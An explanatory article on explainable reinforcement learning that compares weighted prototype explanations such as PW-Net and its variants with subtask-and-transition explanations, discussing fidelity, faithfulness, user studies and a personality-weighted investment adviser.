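# Explaining sequential decisions by weighted prototypical behaviours and by subtasks with explicit transitions

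## Policies, prototypes, subtasks and what an explanation should do

Explainable reinforcement learning studies why AI agents that have learned through trial, error and reward act as they do. Such agents play video games, move robots and control machinery. Many choose their actions with a neural network whose computation people cannot read directly. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain an agent's whole policy, a sequence of its actions or a single action. Only 13 of the papers explain sequences.

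Two forms of explanation suit an agent that acts step by step. One is a short list of typical behaviours or situations, each weighted by how much it counts towards the current action. The other is a breakdown of the task into subtasks, with the conditions that move the agent from one to the next.

### The decision problem

Take a delivery robot in an office building. It collects a parcel from the mail room on the ground floor, rides the lift to the third floor and hands the parcel over. On the way it must not bump into anybody or run its battery flat. Researchers usually write such a problem as a Markov decision process, which Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, defines by five ingredients:

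- A set of states S. For the robot, a state holds its position, its battery charge, whether it carries a parcel, and where the nearest person stands.
- A set of actions A, such as "forward", "turn left" and "stop".
- Transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Forward" might move the robot one metre with probability 0.95 and leave it in place, wheels slipping, with probability 0.05.
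- A reward r(s, a), say +10 for a delivery and −5 for a bump.
- A discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The name "Markov" stands for an assumption: the next state depends on the present state and action, and the earlier history adds nothing. A policy, written π(a | s), is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into a probability for each action. When the robot follows its policy it produces a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, and the return of that trajectory is

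r(s₀, a₀) + γ · r(s₁, a₁) + γ² · r(s₂, a₂) + …

With γ = 0.95, a delivery worth 10 counts for about 6.0 if it comes after ten steps and about 3.6 if it comes after twenty. Learning means searching for the policy with the highest expected return, and this search does not favour policies that people can understand. In practice a robot seldom has the full state, so its policy must work from an observation, such as a camera image.

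### What a heat map leaves out

Suppose the robot slows down halfway along a corridor. A popular way to explain this is a heat map, or saliency map. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) describes the method as measuring how much a small change in each input feature would change the network's output. Laid over the robot's camera image, the map might highlight a person at the far end of the corridor, which would partly explain why the robot slowed.

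Suppose the robot's battery is low, so it drives past the recipient's door, takes the lift back down to charge and returns half an hour later. Each heat map relates one image to one action, so even with a complete set of maps from the trip, the viewer has to work out that the steps belonged together. A heat map also shows which parts of an image mattered without showing how they led to the action. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this problem with an estate agent who says that a house's price comes from its roof and backyard but doesn't explain how. A better agent would point to comparable houses and their prices.

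Viewers fill these gaps with their own stories. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested a well-known one about Breakout, the Atari game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. Heat maps of a trained agent highlight the area around a gap in the wall, and people had concluded that the agent learns to aim the ball through such tunnels. If so, the highlighted area should follow the tunnel when it moves. The researchers mirrored the brick pattern inside the game, which moved the tunnel, and the highlighted area did not move with it. They also collected 46 claims about agents that other papers had based on heat maps, and found further experimental evidence behind three.

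Heat maps can expose a suspicious cue. In a user study in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), people watched an agent that had learned to rely on extra "hint" pixels in the picture. From video alone, 67.7% thought it was mainly using the ball. With heat maps added, 67.7% correctly picked the hint pixels. Explaining a whole course of action takes more than heat maps. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) follows the heat maps of an aircraft-steering agent through a complete flight and interprets them by dividing the flight into an early phase, a phase of avoiding a no-fly zone and a final phase. Much of the explanation comes from these phase names, which people added afterwards.

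### Weighted behaviours

The first form of explanation puts the names into a formula:

action(t) = Σₖ wₖ(t) · aₖ(t)

Here aₖ(t) is the action that behaviour k would take at time t, and wₖ(t) is its behaviour weight. The weights are often non-negative and add up to 1, which makes the action a weighted average.

The robot's action could be its speed, with "head for the goal" driving at 1.0 metres per second, "give way to a person" at 0.2, and "pass through a doorway" at 0.5. With weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the robot drives at 0.30 + 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.47 metres per second, and the explanation is that it slowed mainly to give way. A plot of the weights over time also explains the whole stretch of driving, with the weight on "give way" rising from near zero as the person approaches and falling again once the person has passed.

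The meaning of a weight of 0.6 depends on what it is attached to. If it is attached to an example state, such as a recorded moment with a person in a narrow corridor, the weight comes from a similarity score, which typically rises as the present state gets closer to the example, and aₖ is the action that goes with the example. If it is attached to a whole policy, such as a cautious driver running alongside a fast one, the weight is that policy's share of control, and a reader who takes it for a probability will misunderstand the robot. If it is attached to a concept such as "person close", the weight is usually the probability that the concept applies, and aₖ is how far the concept shifts the action.

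Averaging can also produce an action that no behaviour recommends. If one behaviour would swerve left around an obstacle and another would swerve right, equal weights send the robot straight into it. When actions are separate choices, such as "stop" or "turn", they can't be averaged, so a system has to combine their scores or probabilities instead.

The idea of deciding by comparison with examples comes from case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem using known solutions to similar ones. AI researchers were studying it in the 1980s, and Rudin and colleagues describe how it entered neural networks. In 2018 Li and colleagues built an image classifier with a layer of learned prototypes. It classifies a handwritten digit by its distances from 15 of these prototypes. A year later Chen and colleagues did the same with parts of images. Their network labels a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because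 its head and wing bars resemble typical ones from the training pictures. Its accuracy on 200 kinds of bird was comparable to that of black-box networks. Both networks classify still pictures. Applying this approach to an agent is harder, because each action changes what the agent must compare next.

### Subtasks and transitions

The second form of explanation consists of the current subtask, the condition for leaving it, and the next subtask. For the robot, all explanations of this form fit in a small table.

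| Current subtask | Condition for leaving | Next subtask |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch | parcel is on board | Deliver |
| Deliver | recipient has taken the parcel | Fetch |
| Deliver | charge falls below 15% | Charge |
| Charge | charge reaches 90% | Deliver |

The puzzling trip past the recipient's door now takes one line to explain. The charge fell below 15%, so the robot switched to Charge, and it will go back to Deliver at 90%. (These transitions between subtasks are part of the agent. The transition probabilities of the Markov decision process are part of the world around it.)

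The current subtask also acts as memory. When the robot is beside the charger with a parcel on board and the battery at 50%, it stays put if the subtask is Charge and drives on if it is Deliver. Position, parcel and battery are the same in both cases, so a policy based only on those could not behave correctly in both.

Switching is the limiting case of weighting, in which one behaviour has weight 1 and all others 0. The table also gives the reason for each switch, which some diagrams with boxes and arrows omit. Saulières describes the abstract policy graphs of Topin and Veloso (2019), in which each box is a group of similar states with the action the agent takes there, and each arrow is labelled with the probability of passing from one group to another. If the arrow to the charger is labelled 0.3, a reader learns how often the robot goes there but has to guess why. In other systems, the arrows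 are labelled with switching conditions and each box contains its own policy, which makes the whole agent a state machine. Reward machines include a similar diagram in the definition of the task itself.

Subtasks come from hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a low-level policy for each subtask and a high-level policy that chooses among them. Its inventors mostly wanted better performance and wider generalisation, and readability was a by-product. Of the 20 hierarchical methods that Saulières lists, 12 aim at readability. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) say that subtasks help human observers by describing behaviour at a larger scale, since people can follow "reach the stairs" and then "descend to the first floor" but make little sense of the forces at a robot's joints. They add that not all hierarchical methods give readable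 behaviour, and that a poor division of the task can slow learning or rule out the best policy. A ready-made skill for opening doors may fail on a stuck door that needs a push and a jiggle.

### Built in or fitted afterwards

Either form of explanation can be built into the policy or fitted to it afterwards. It is built in if the robot's software actually computes its speed as the weighted sum above. If the robot runs on a black-box policy, researchers can fit an explanation to it, most simply by behavioural cloning. They record many pairs of state and action from the policy, train a surrogate (a simpler model, such as a small decision tree) to predict the action from the state, and read the surrogate instead of the original policy. Among the papers that Saulières groups under interpretable policies, 54 learn a readable policy directly and 34 fit a surrogate, half of them decision trees.

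Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for building explanations into the model. She reasons that an explanation fitted to a model afterwards must be wrong somewhere, because one that always matched the model could replace it. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong and the user cannot tell which. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, answer that "inherently interpretable" is itself a claim that needs proof. Their example is attention, a component of language networks that weights the parts of a text. Researchers had treated those weights as explanations until later experiments cast doubt on that reading.

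Both points apply to the robot. Because the sum is built in, the arithmetic is not in doubt. But people chose the label "give way to a person", and the network behind that weight might be reacting to the shiny floor outside the kitchen, where people tend to stand. This problem is worse for a wrapper, which passes the decisions of an already trained network through prototypes or concepts. The prototypes take part in the computation, but the features that feed them still come from a black box.

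### Fidelity and faithfulness

Two measures of quality follow from this. Fidelity is how closely a surrogate or wrapper reproduces the original policy's actions or reward. Faithfulness is whether the explanation identifies what actually produced the action. Bekkemoen finds no clear distinction between the two terms in published work, and *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) uses "fidelity" for agreement with the model's underlying mechanisms, which is faithfulness as defined here. Jacovi and Goldberg separate both from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They would grade faithfulness by degree, because hardly any explanation could pass a strict yes-or-no test.

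Fidelity is hard to define for an agent that acts in sequence, because it can mean matching the agent's actions or matching its reward, and one doesn't guarantee the other. A surrogate that agrees with the original on 98% of steps has, if its errors fall independently, only about a 36% chance of getting through 50 steps without a disagreement, and a single wrong action can take it into states that its training data never covered. *ORCAID* (2026), which fits rule-based surrogates to control policies, notes that small deviations compound and lead to different trajectories. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a decision tree replaced a network that balances a pole on a cart. The network kept the pole nearly upright with smooth pushes. When the tree controlled the cart alone, it also kept the pole up, but it did so by flipping the force rapidly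 back and forth while the pole swung about half a radian to either side.

The two scores can even conflict. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), one surrogate for a Ms. Pac-Man agent had a fidelity of 82.9% but played badly, while another, for a Road Runner agent, had a fidelity of 54.7% but played slightly better than the original. Fidelity also depends on the test cases. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026), a surrogate built to explain one case matched its original markedly worse close to that case than across the wider neighbourhood. To interpret a fidelity figure, readers therefore need to know what it compares and on which states.

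An explanation can have high fidelity without being faithful. Rudin's example is a model that uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both features are correlated with race in the data she discusses, so a surrogate could predict the model's output fairly accurately with a rule about race. The surrogate would have high fidelity, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the model used race. Rudin thinks something like this happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in US courts, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

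Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured a gap of this kind between language models. They gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages, then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how far each model's answer shifted. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the median pair of models scored 0.718 on the answers and 0.451 on which sentences mattered. Over the full set of questions, then, a model that gave the same answers as another was a much weaker guide to what those answers depended on. Part of the higher score arose because both models knew the right answer, and on questions that both got right the gap reversed.

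## Example states chosen by people: a wrapped racing-car agent

Car Racing is a small driving game in Gym, OpenAI's collection of test environments for reinforcement learning. The agent sees the car and the track from above and earns reward for driving around the track quickly without leaving the road. At each step it sets three numbers for steering (from −1 for full left to +1 for full right), acceleration, and braking, so it can steer and brake at the same time.

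Kenny, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, built a wrapper around an agent that already drove well in this game. Their Prototype-Wrapper Network, or PW-Net, keeps most of the original network but replaces its last step with a comparison between the current picture and a few example states that people picked. The code's readme (*Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net)*, Ecosyste.ms) lists "right turn", "left turn", "accelerate" and "brake" as the four examples for driving. When the car steers right, the explanation is that the road resembles the right-turn example, and the user can look at both pictures.

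### From a picture to an action

The black-box policy works in two stages. An encoder f turns the picture s into a list of numbers z = f(s), and a last linear layer turns z into the action, a = Wz + b. PW-Net freezes the encoder, so its numbers never change again, and discards the linear layer. Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco (2023), in *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions*, write out what takes its place:

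1. People choose a prototype for each kind of action, such as a picture of the car entering a right-hand bend. The encoder processes it exactly as it processes the current picture.
2. A small projection network, a separate one for each prototype, turns the encoder's numbers into a new list. This gives z′ for the current picture and p for the prototype.
3. The squared distance d² between z′ and p gives the similarity score, sim = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)). The tiny constant ε prevents a division by zero.
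4. PW-Net multiplies each similarity score by a weight that people set by hand, and adds up the results for each action.

This is a special case of the weighted sum of behaviours from the previous section. The similarity score is wₖ(t), which changes over time, and the hand-set weight is aₖ, the fixed action that goes with the example. The scores do not add up to 1, so a score of 0.6 doesn't mean that a prototype has 60% of the control.

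The formula for the score comes from the bird classifier that Chen and colleagues built in 2019. The score falls steeply close to the prototype and flattens further away. With ε = 0.00001, a perfect match scores about 11.5, a squared distance of 1 scores 0.69, and a squared distance of 100 scores 0.01.

Suppose the current picture lies at a squared distance of 0.1 from "right turn" and 4 from "left turn". Then

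sim(right) = log(1.1 / 0.1) ≈ 2.40

sim(left) = log(5 / 4) ≈ 0.22

With a weight of +1 on "right turn" and −1 on "left turn", the sum is about 2.17 before rounding. Steering must be between −1 and +1, so Borzillo and colleagues pass the sum through tanh, which maps any number into that range. The result is 0.97, or nearly full right.

The two scores hold more information than the steering value. If the picture is at a squared distance of 0.1 from both prototypes, it resembles both, and the car goes straight because the scores cancel. If both squared distances are 100, the car also goes straight, but because the picture resembles neither prototype. In a scene far from all four prototypes, every score is close to zero and the car hardly steers, accelerates or brakes. Near-zero scores could therefore serve as a warning sign, provided the projection networks place strange pictures far from the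 prototypes.

### What training fixes and what it leaves free

PW-Net learns by behavioural cloning from the black-box policy, and training changes only the projection networks. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Heterogeneous Energy Storage Systems* (Xiong, Tang and colleagues, 2023), which adopts the design to run batteries and hydrogen tanks, describes the procedure in detail. Because the projections keep changing during training, the program recomputes each prototype's position for every batch of data and stores the final positions for later use. The paper also explains that people should set the output weights because, if the network learned them, one prototype could end up driving several unintended actions.

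So the prototypes and weights are fixed, but what counts as "similar" is learned. The projection for "right turn" may therefore respond to something other than the bend, just as the delivery robot's "give way" weight might respond to a shiny floor.

A projection network could learn an especially easy shortcut, which is to compute the original policy's steering value. The last layer of the black-box policy was linear, so this value is just a weighted sum of the numbers in z. The distance to "right turn" would then measure how far the original policy's current steering differs from its steering in the example. The wrapper's arithmetic would be exactly as described, but "this resembles a right turn" would mean little more than "the original policy is turning right". Such a wrapper could still drive well, so high reward does not rule out this shortcut.

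Two states can reasonably count as similar even when they look different. *ProtoX* (2022), an earlier prototype-based explainer, combines visual similarity with what it calls scenario similarity, because an agent may take the same action for the same reason in states that look different. For example, a left bend near the start of the track and one near a patch of grass may require the same steering. But a user who gets a single score cannot tell which kind of similarity produced it.

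### Prototypes from people or from data

Choosing prototypes by hand requires someone who knows the task. It is disputed whether this is worth the effort, and the energy-storage study provides the best numerical evidence that it is.

Xiong and colleagues simulated a solar power station with a battery and a hydrogen store. Every hour for a day, the agent decides how much to charge or discharge the battery, and whether to make hydrogen with an electrolyser or turn it back into electricity with fuel cells. The reward is the income from selling electricity minus the cost of running and wearing out the equipment. A state consists of a few readings, such as the electricity price, the solar output and the level of each store, so the researchers could write the prototypes from common sense. The prototype for charging the battery has a low price, high solar output and a nearly empty battery, while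 the one for discharging has a high price, low solar output and a full battery. The prototypes have weights of +1 and −1, so the battery's action is the difference between the two similarity scores.

They tested this on four set-ups. The average reward was between 7.4 and 23.6 with human-designed prototypes, and between −7,738 and −5,055 with prototypes the network learned itself. A third version took its prototypes from k-means, an algorithm that sorts data into clusters and finds the centre of each. This version did worse than the human-designed prototypes in three set-ups but better in the fourth, which had only hydrogen storage (an average reward of 9.4 against 7.5).

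The wrapper sometimes reduced earnings. With both kinds of storage and all expenses included, the human-designed wrapper earned 7.4, 40% less than the black-box policy's 12.4, though the wrapper's results varied a good deal between runs. With a battery alone, the wrapper earned slightly more than the black box, 15.7 against 14.7.

The experiment doesn't show whether the learned version collapsed because people hadn't chosen its prototypes. That version also used one projection network for all prototypes, while the human-designed version used separate networks, and this difference could have contributed to the collapse or caused it.

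Borzillo and colleagues showed that learned prototypes can work. In their Shared-PW-Net, each action has a few slots that are filled from a shared pool of prototypes. Each slot starts as a blend of all the prototypes and narrows to a single one over 30 rounds of training. A penalty keeps the slots of one action from settling on the same prototype. Because the learned prototypes are lists of numbers that people can't interpret, the program replaces each one with the nearest state from the recorded data every second round after the first ten.

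In Car Racing, Shared-PW-Net earned a reward of 219.4, compared with 218.6 for the original PW-Net and 218.4 for the black-box policy. Shared-PW-Net used a single projection network and learned its output weights, so neither feature necessarily harms the driving. Borzillo and colleagues attribute much of the result to better starting prototypes, which they obtain by clustering the states in which the original agent used an action strongly and taking the cluster centres. Their results limit this claim, because the better start raised the reward from 211.5 to 219.2 with four prototypes, but a random start already reached 219.1 with six.

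The same experiments show that reward can be only loosely related to how closely an agent matches the black-box policy's actions. Two simpler variants with learned prototypes earned almost identical rewards, 112.1 and 112.0, but their average squared errors against those actions were 343.8 and 2.9.

In Shared-PW-Net, each example no longer has a single name. In a version with six prototypes, one stands for both steering left and accelerating, which the researchers associate with road that has no pronounced curves. Two others stand for both steering right and braking. A person can make sense of this, since drivers brake for bends, but a prototype's name now depends on which action the user asks about. Xiong and colleagues wanted to prevent this by setting the weights by hand.

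### Selecting the examples first and training afterwards

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, keep PW-Net's design and automate only the choice of examples. They think learned prototypes failed because a single training process had to find good examples and good actions at the same time. Their method finds the examples first, fixes them, and then trains the wrapper as usual.

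They first run the black-box policy and sort the recorded states by action. In a game with separate moves, each move is a class. For driving, they split the action into accelerate, brake, left and right, and file each state under the largest of the four. For robots with many joints, they use only the size of each control signal and ignore its direction. A joint that pushes hard forwards therefore falls into the same class as one that pushes hard backwards, and a single example has to represent both movements.

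A small network next rearranges the encoded states with two aims. It should gather the states of each class around an artificial centre, called a proxy, and keep other classes away. (The formula printed in the paper would do the reverse, apparently because it keeps the signs of a version written for similarities and applies them to distances.) The network should also respect the shape of the data. Vamshi and Yang assume that neighbouring states lie roughly on a flat sheet, three-dimensional in their experiments, within the much larger space of possible encodings. Two states on the same sheet count as similar even when they are some way apart. If o is the distance off the sheet and p the distance along it, the similarity is

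1 / (1 + o²)^Nα × 1 / (1 + p)^Nβ

With Nα = 4 and Nβ = 0.5, values used in the tests, the similarity is 0.71 after moving one unit along the sheet and 0.06 after moving one unit off it. When the search ends, the recorded state nearest to each proxy becomes the prototype for that class. The search takes about seven hours on one graphics processor, or two hours if the calculations run in parallel.

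The table gives the average rewards for three of the six test environments. In BipedalWalker, a simulated robot has to walk on two legs. In Pong, the Atari table-tennis game, the reward is the margin of victory in points.

| Method | Car Racing | BipedalWalker | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box policy | 219.6 | 312.3 | 12.1 |
| PW-Net | 220.7 | 308.3 | 10.7 |
| PW-Net with automatically selected prototypes | 220.9 | 312.1 | 15.0 |
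| Prototypes learned jointly with the task | −10.2 | 197.9 | 8.6 |
| Cluster centres from k-means | −1.6 | −105.7 | −19.5 |

In Car Racing, the PW-Net wrapper drives as well as the original agent with either kind of selected prototype. Replacing the whole network with something readable can be much harder. VIPER, which imitates a policy with a decision tree, scored −92.4 on BipedalWalker. PW-Net avoids most of that loss in performance by keeping the original encoder, but it leaves the encoder unexplained.

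Some comparisons in the table are weaker than they look. Vamshi and Yang say they evaluated all methods under identical conditions, but later explain that they kept PW-Net's Car Racing and Pong figures from the 2023 paper because they could not faithfully reproduce the human-chosen prototypes. The gap of more than four points in Pong between human-chosen and automatic prototypes therefore combines results from two studies. The lead over the black-box policy, 15.0 against 12.1, is safer evidence because they reran the black-box policies.

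They did rerun PW-Net on BipedalWalker, but without human-chosen examples. They defined an idealised action, with one control at 1 or −1 and the rest at 0, and took the recorded state closest to it. They report that Kenny and colleagues did the same for this environment. The difference between 308.3 and 312.1 therefore comes from comparing two automatic rules for choosing examples.

The score of −10.2 for jointly learned prototypes also calls for caution. Borzillo and colleagues tested a variant under the same label, PW-Net*, in the same game with the same pre-trained driver, and it earned 112.1. Both scores are far below 219, so learning everything at once does seem to hurt performance, but the large gap between them suggests that implementation details matter a lot.

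A wrapper can play differently from the policy it came from. In Borzillo and colleagues' Pong tests, Shared-PW-Net chose the same move as the black-box policy about 88% of the time and won by 13.0 points on average, against 11.9 for the original. Vamshi and Yang suggest that comparison with representative examples can generalise better than the original last layer. The disagreement does no harm if the wrapper replaces the original policy. If the black-box policy keeps playing and the wrapper only explains it, Rudin's objection to fitted explanations applies, and about one explanation in eight is for a move the policy didn't choose.

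A single still image is also a limited example in Pong, because it doesn't show which way the ball is moving. The agent receives several consecutive frames together, and a prototype contains four. Four frames are enough to show the ball moving, but a longer manoeuvre would need prototypes that span more time.

Overall, the rewards support automatic selection more strongly than the energy-storage study did. Careful selection from data can match human choice, and it also works where it is hard to imagine a person choosing. In one environment Vamshi and Yang tested, a simulated human body must stand up. The state is a long list of measurements with no picture, and the agent sets 17 controls at once, so it makes little sense to ask an expert for "the typical state" for one of those controls. The policy using automatically selected prototypes received a reward of about 75,100, compared with about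 74,900 for the black-box policy, a difference well within the variation between runs.

Adding more prototypes does not always increase reward. In BipedalWalker, reward rose with the number of prototypes and then levelled off, while in Pong it rose and then fell. Vamshi and Yang attribute the fall to noise in the encoding of raw images.

But people chose the prototypes to be meaningful to users, not to increase reward, and a game score cannot measure how meaningful they are.

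### What users gained from the examples

In their user study, Kenny and colleagues reported better trust calibration and task performance with PW-Nets than with standard explanation methods or unexplained black boxes. Trust calibration is the match between how far people rely on a system and how far they should. Vamshi and Yang write that, with human-chosen prototypes, users in the 2023 study formed accurate expectations of the agent and could predict both its successes and its failures. Comparing PW-Nets with other explanations is a more demanding test than comparing them with no explanation, since almost any added information might help.

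Task performance is also a better measure than opinion. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) criticise the field for leaving people out of its evaluations or asking them only how confident they feel or how well they think they understand. Gyevnar and Towers want studies to measure what people can do with an explanation, such as finding a fault in an agent or working with it in a team.

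Vamshi and Yang recruited two groups of 25 people and showed both the same 20 scenes from Car Racing. Ten scenes came from the ordinary game, and the agent drove safely in all of them. The other ten came from a modified game with new types of road and red obstacles, and the agent failed in all of them. One group saw the automatically selected prototypes. The control group read that the car had learned from millions of simulations to complete the track as fast as possible, and that no explanation was available. Everyone then rated, on a five-point scale, whether the car would drive safely.

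The two groups gave similar ratings for the familiar scenes. For the unfamiliar ones, the people who saw prototypes rated the car more accurately, while the control group tended to think it safer than it was. This is useful because overestimating an agent in conditions it never trained for is dangerous, and showing people four pictures is an easy way to help prevent that.

The experiment does not show why the pictures helped. Every familiar scene was safe and every unfamiliar scene ended in failure, so a participant could get all 20 right with the rule "if it looks odd, it will crash". The prototypes show ordinary road, which makes odd road easier to recognise. Four random snapshots of normal driving might have worked as well, even if they had played no part in the agent's decisions. Testing this would have required a control group that saw such snapshots, but the comparison group saw no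 pictures. Participants also predicted only whether the car would be safe, not whether it would brake or turn, which is what a prototype for "brake" or "left turn" should help them predict.

The study also doesn't settle who should choose the examples, because no group made predictions from human-chosen prototypes. Participants rated how well the human-chosen and automatically selected prototypes represented their actions, on a scale from 1 to 5. The two kinds scored about the same for acceleration, and people slightly preferred the human choices for the other actions. Vamshi and Yang call the differences marginal and conclude that automatic selection is comparably interpretable in practice. The ratings support a narrower claim, that the automatic examples look nearly as typical. An experiment on whether they are as useful would need to give both kinds to people who must predict the car's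 next action. It would also need to include some strange stretches of road that the car handles well and some ordinary bends where it goes off the road.

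## Five investment agents combined by weight

A prototype in PW-Net is one recorded moment with a fixed action, but a prototype can also be a whole policy that acts for years and changes what it does over time. *Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Affinity for Personalized Prosperity Management* (Maree and Omlin, 2022) combines five such policies into an investment adviser for customers of a Norwegian bank. Every month the adviser divides 10,000 kroner between a savings account, property funds, stocks, luxury items and extra mortgage repayments. Five agents, each representing one of the "Big Five" personality traits from psychology, propose a division: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A sixth, the orchestrating agent, gives each of the five a weight, and the adviser divides the money according to the weighted average of their proposals. A customer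 could then read that the plan is, say, 24% conscientious and 14% extraverted.

An earlier system, described in *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts* (Akrour, Tateo and Peters, 2020), shares features with both this design and PW-Net. It also mixes several simple policies, but ties each one to a prototypical state from recorded behaviour. These mixtures matched neural networks on standard control tasks.

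### A penalty for acting out of character

Reward alone would have made the five agents identical, because on Maree and Omlin's price data the most profitable plan is to buy nothing but stocks. To get five different investors, they gave each agent a prior, which is a list of target shares that people set before training. They then subtracted a penalty for straying from it:

J = E[reward] − λ · L

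L = (1/M) · Σⱼ (āⱼ − pⱼ)²

Here āⱼ is the agent's average share for investment j, pⱼ is the target share, and M = 5 is the number of investments. The penalty's weight is λ, which was 2 for the trait agents. The conscientiousness agent's prior puts 65% into mortgage repayments and nothing into stocks. If that agent bought only stocks, L would be about 0.30 and the penalty 0.60.

Maree and Omlin call this method affinity-based reinforcement learning. They introduced it in *Reinforcement Learning Your Way* (2022) with an agent that crosses a grid and prefers right turns. Maree's doctoral dissertation, *Affinity-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), gives the agent a prior of 0% left, 40% straight on and 60% right. To reach a target on its left, the agent makes a series of right turns, although a single left turn would be shorter.

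The prior is the same in every state, and the penalty compares averages. The penalty therefore roughly fixes how much of each action the agent takes overall, while the reward determines the timing.

*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises the method for being sensitive to the combination of λ and prior, and points out that a prior is hard to write for a complex problem. The paper discusses a test in a role-playing game where the prior favoured a virtuous action. The agent chose that action more often as λ rose, until its behaviour nearly matched the prior.

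### From a bank's rankings to five investors

To write priors for personality traits, Maree and Omlin turned to a panel of banking experts. The panel scored how much each trait should value five properties of an investment: high returns, liquidity (how easily the owner can turn it into cash), a low entry price, low risk, and novelty. These scores run from −2 to 2. Each type of investment also received a rating from 0 to 1 on the same properties. Multiplying the scores by the ratings and adding up gives the link between a trait and an investment. For conscientiousness and mortgage repayments, the sum is

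1 × 0.50 − 1 × 0.05 − 1 × 1.00 + 2 × 1.00 + 0 × 0.10 = 1.45

For conscientiousness and stocks, the sum is −0.60, mainly because stocks rate poorly on low risk and their liquidity and low entry price add nothing for this trait. Maree and Omlin rescale these sums to coefficients between −1 and 1. Setting the negative coefficients to zero and dividing the others by their total then gives the priors.

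| Investment | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Property | 0 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stocks | 0.84 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Luxury items | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mortgage | 0 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

(The published table has 0.02 for agreeableness and mortgage repayments. That looks like a misprint, since the column would then add up to only 0.82, and the coefficients give 0.20.)

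Maree and Omlin (2022), in *Can Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Manage Prosperity Your Way?*, trained the five agents on a single price history of an American stock index, a Norwegian property index and Norwegian interest rates. Each portfolio starts with a property worth 2 million kroner and a mortgage of the same size. The reward is the monthly change in the portfolio's value. Luxury items lose 20% of their value a year.

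The extraversion agent bought only stocks, so after about 28 years it had 27.7 million kroner, the most that any plan could reach. The openness agent finished with 22.4 million, agreeableness with 20.5, conscientiousness with 18.8 and neuroticism with 16.4. The conscientiousness agent bought property first and later paid off the mortgage. The agreeableness and neuroticism agents moved into savings towards the end. The openness agent began with luxury items and then bought only stocks.

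Maree and Omlin at first took the late move into savings as a sign that the agents had learned to reduce risk with age, although risk is not part of the objective. A few months later, their *Symbolic Explanation of Affinity-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents with Markov Models* (2022) offered a simpler account, that the agents exploit growth early on and meet their prescribed shares towards the end. An agent that must put 44% of its money into savings loses least by doing so late, when stocks have little time left to grow.

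The openness agent does not fit this account. It buys luxury items first, which uses up money that would have had the longest time to grow in stocks and gives the items the longest time to lose value. Maree and Omlin connect the early purchases with openness to new experiences. But the prior sets only the share to spend on luxury items, 16%, and not when to buy them, so the trait can't explain the order.

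### How the orchestrating agent sets the weights

A small recurrent network, which passes information from one time step to the next, produces the customer's personality profile. It takes six years of bank transactions in 97 categories and estimates how strongly each of the five traits applies. Earlier research predicted personality from spending with only modest accuracy, and any error in the profile carries over into the weights.

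Dividing the customer's profile by its total gives the customer's prior. The orchestrating agent then learns five weights that add up to 1, with a penalty (λ = 5) for moving away from that prior. Its reward is a "satisfaction index", calculated by multiplying the value of each holding by the customer's presumed liking for that type of investment and adding up the results. The presumed liking comes from the experts' coefficients and the customer's profile.

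Maree and Omlin present four real customers, A to D. A has a balanced profile, while D scores high on extraversion, agreeableness and openness.

| Prior weight on | Customer A | Customer D |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Extraversion | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Agreeableness | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Neuroticism | 0.25 | 0.13 |

Once the openness agent has finished buying luxury items, both it and the extraversion agent buy only stocks. At the prior weights, these two agents put 0.22 + 0.14 = 36% of A's money into stocks, and 0.23 + 0.27 = 50% of D's. The conscientiousness agent buys no stocks. The agreeableness and neuroticism agents can add at most 40 percentage points for A and 38 for D, depending on how far they have moved into savings. A's share of stocks should therefore be between 36% and 76% in those months, and D's between 50% and 88%.

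Maree and Omlin report that A never had more than 60% of a monthly payment in stocks, while D had up to 90%. A's figure is well below the ceiling, but D's is slightly above it, so either 90% is rounded or the orchestrating agent shifted some weight away from conscientiousness.

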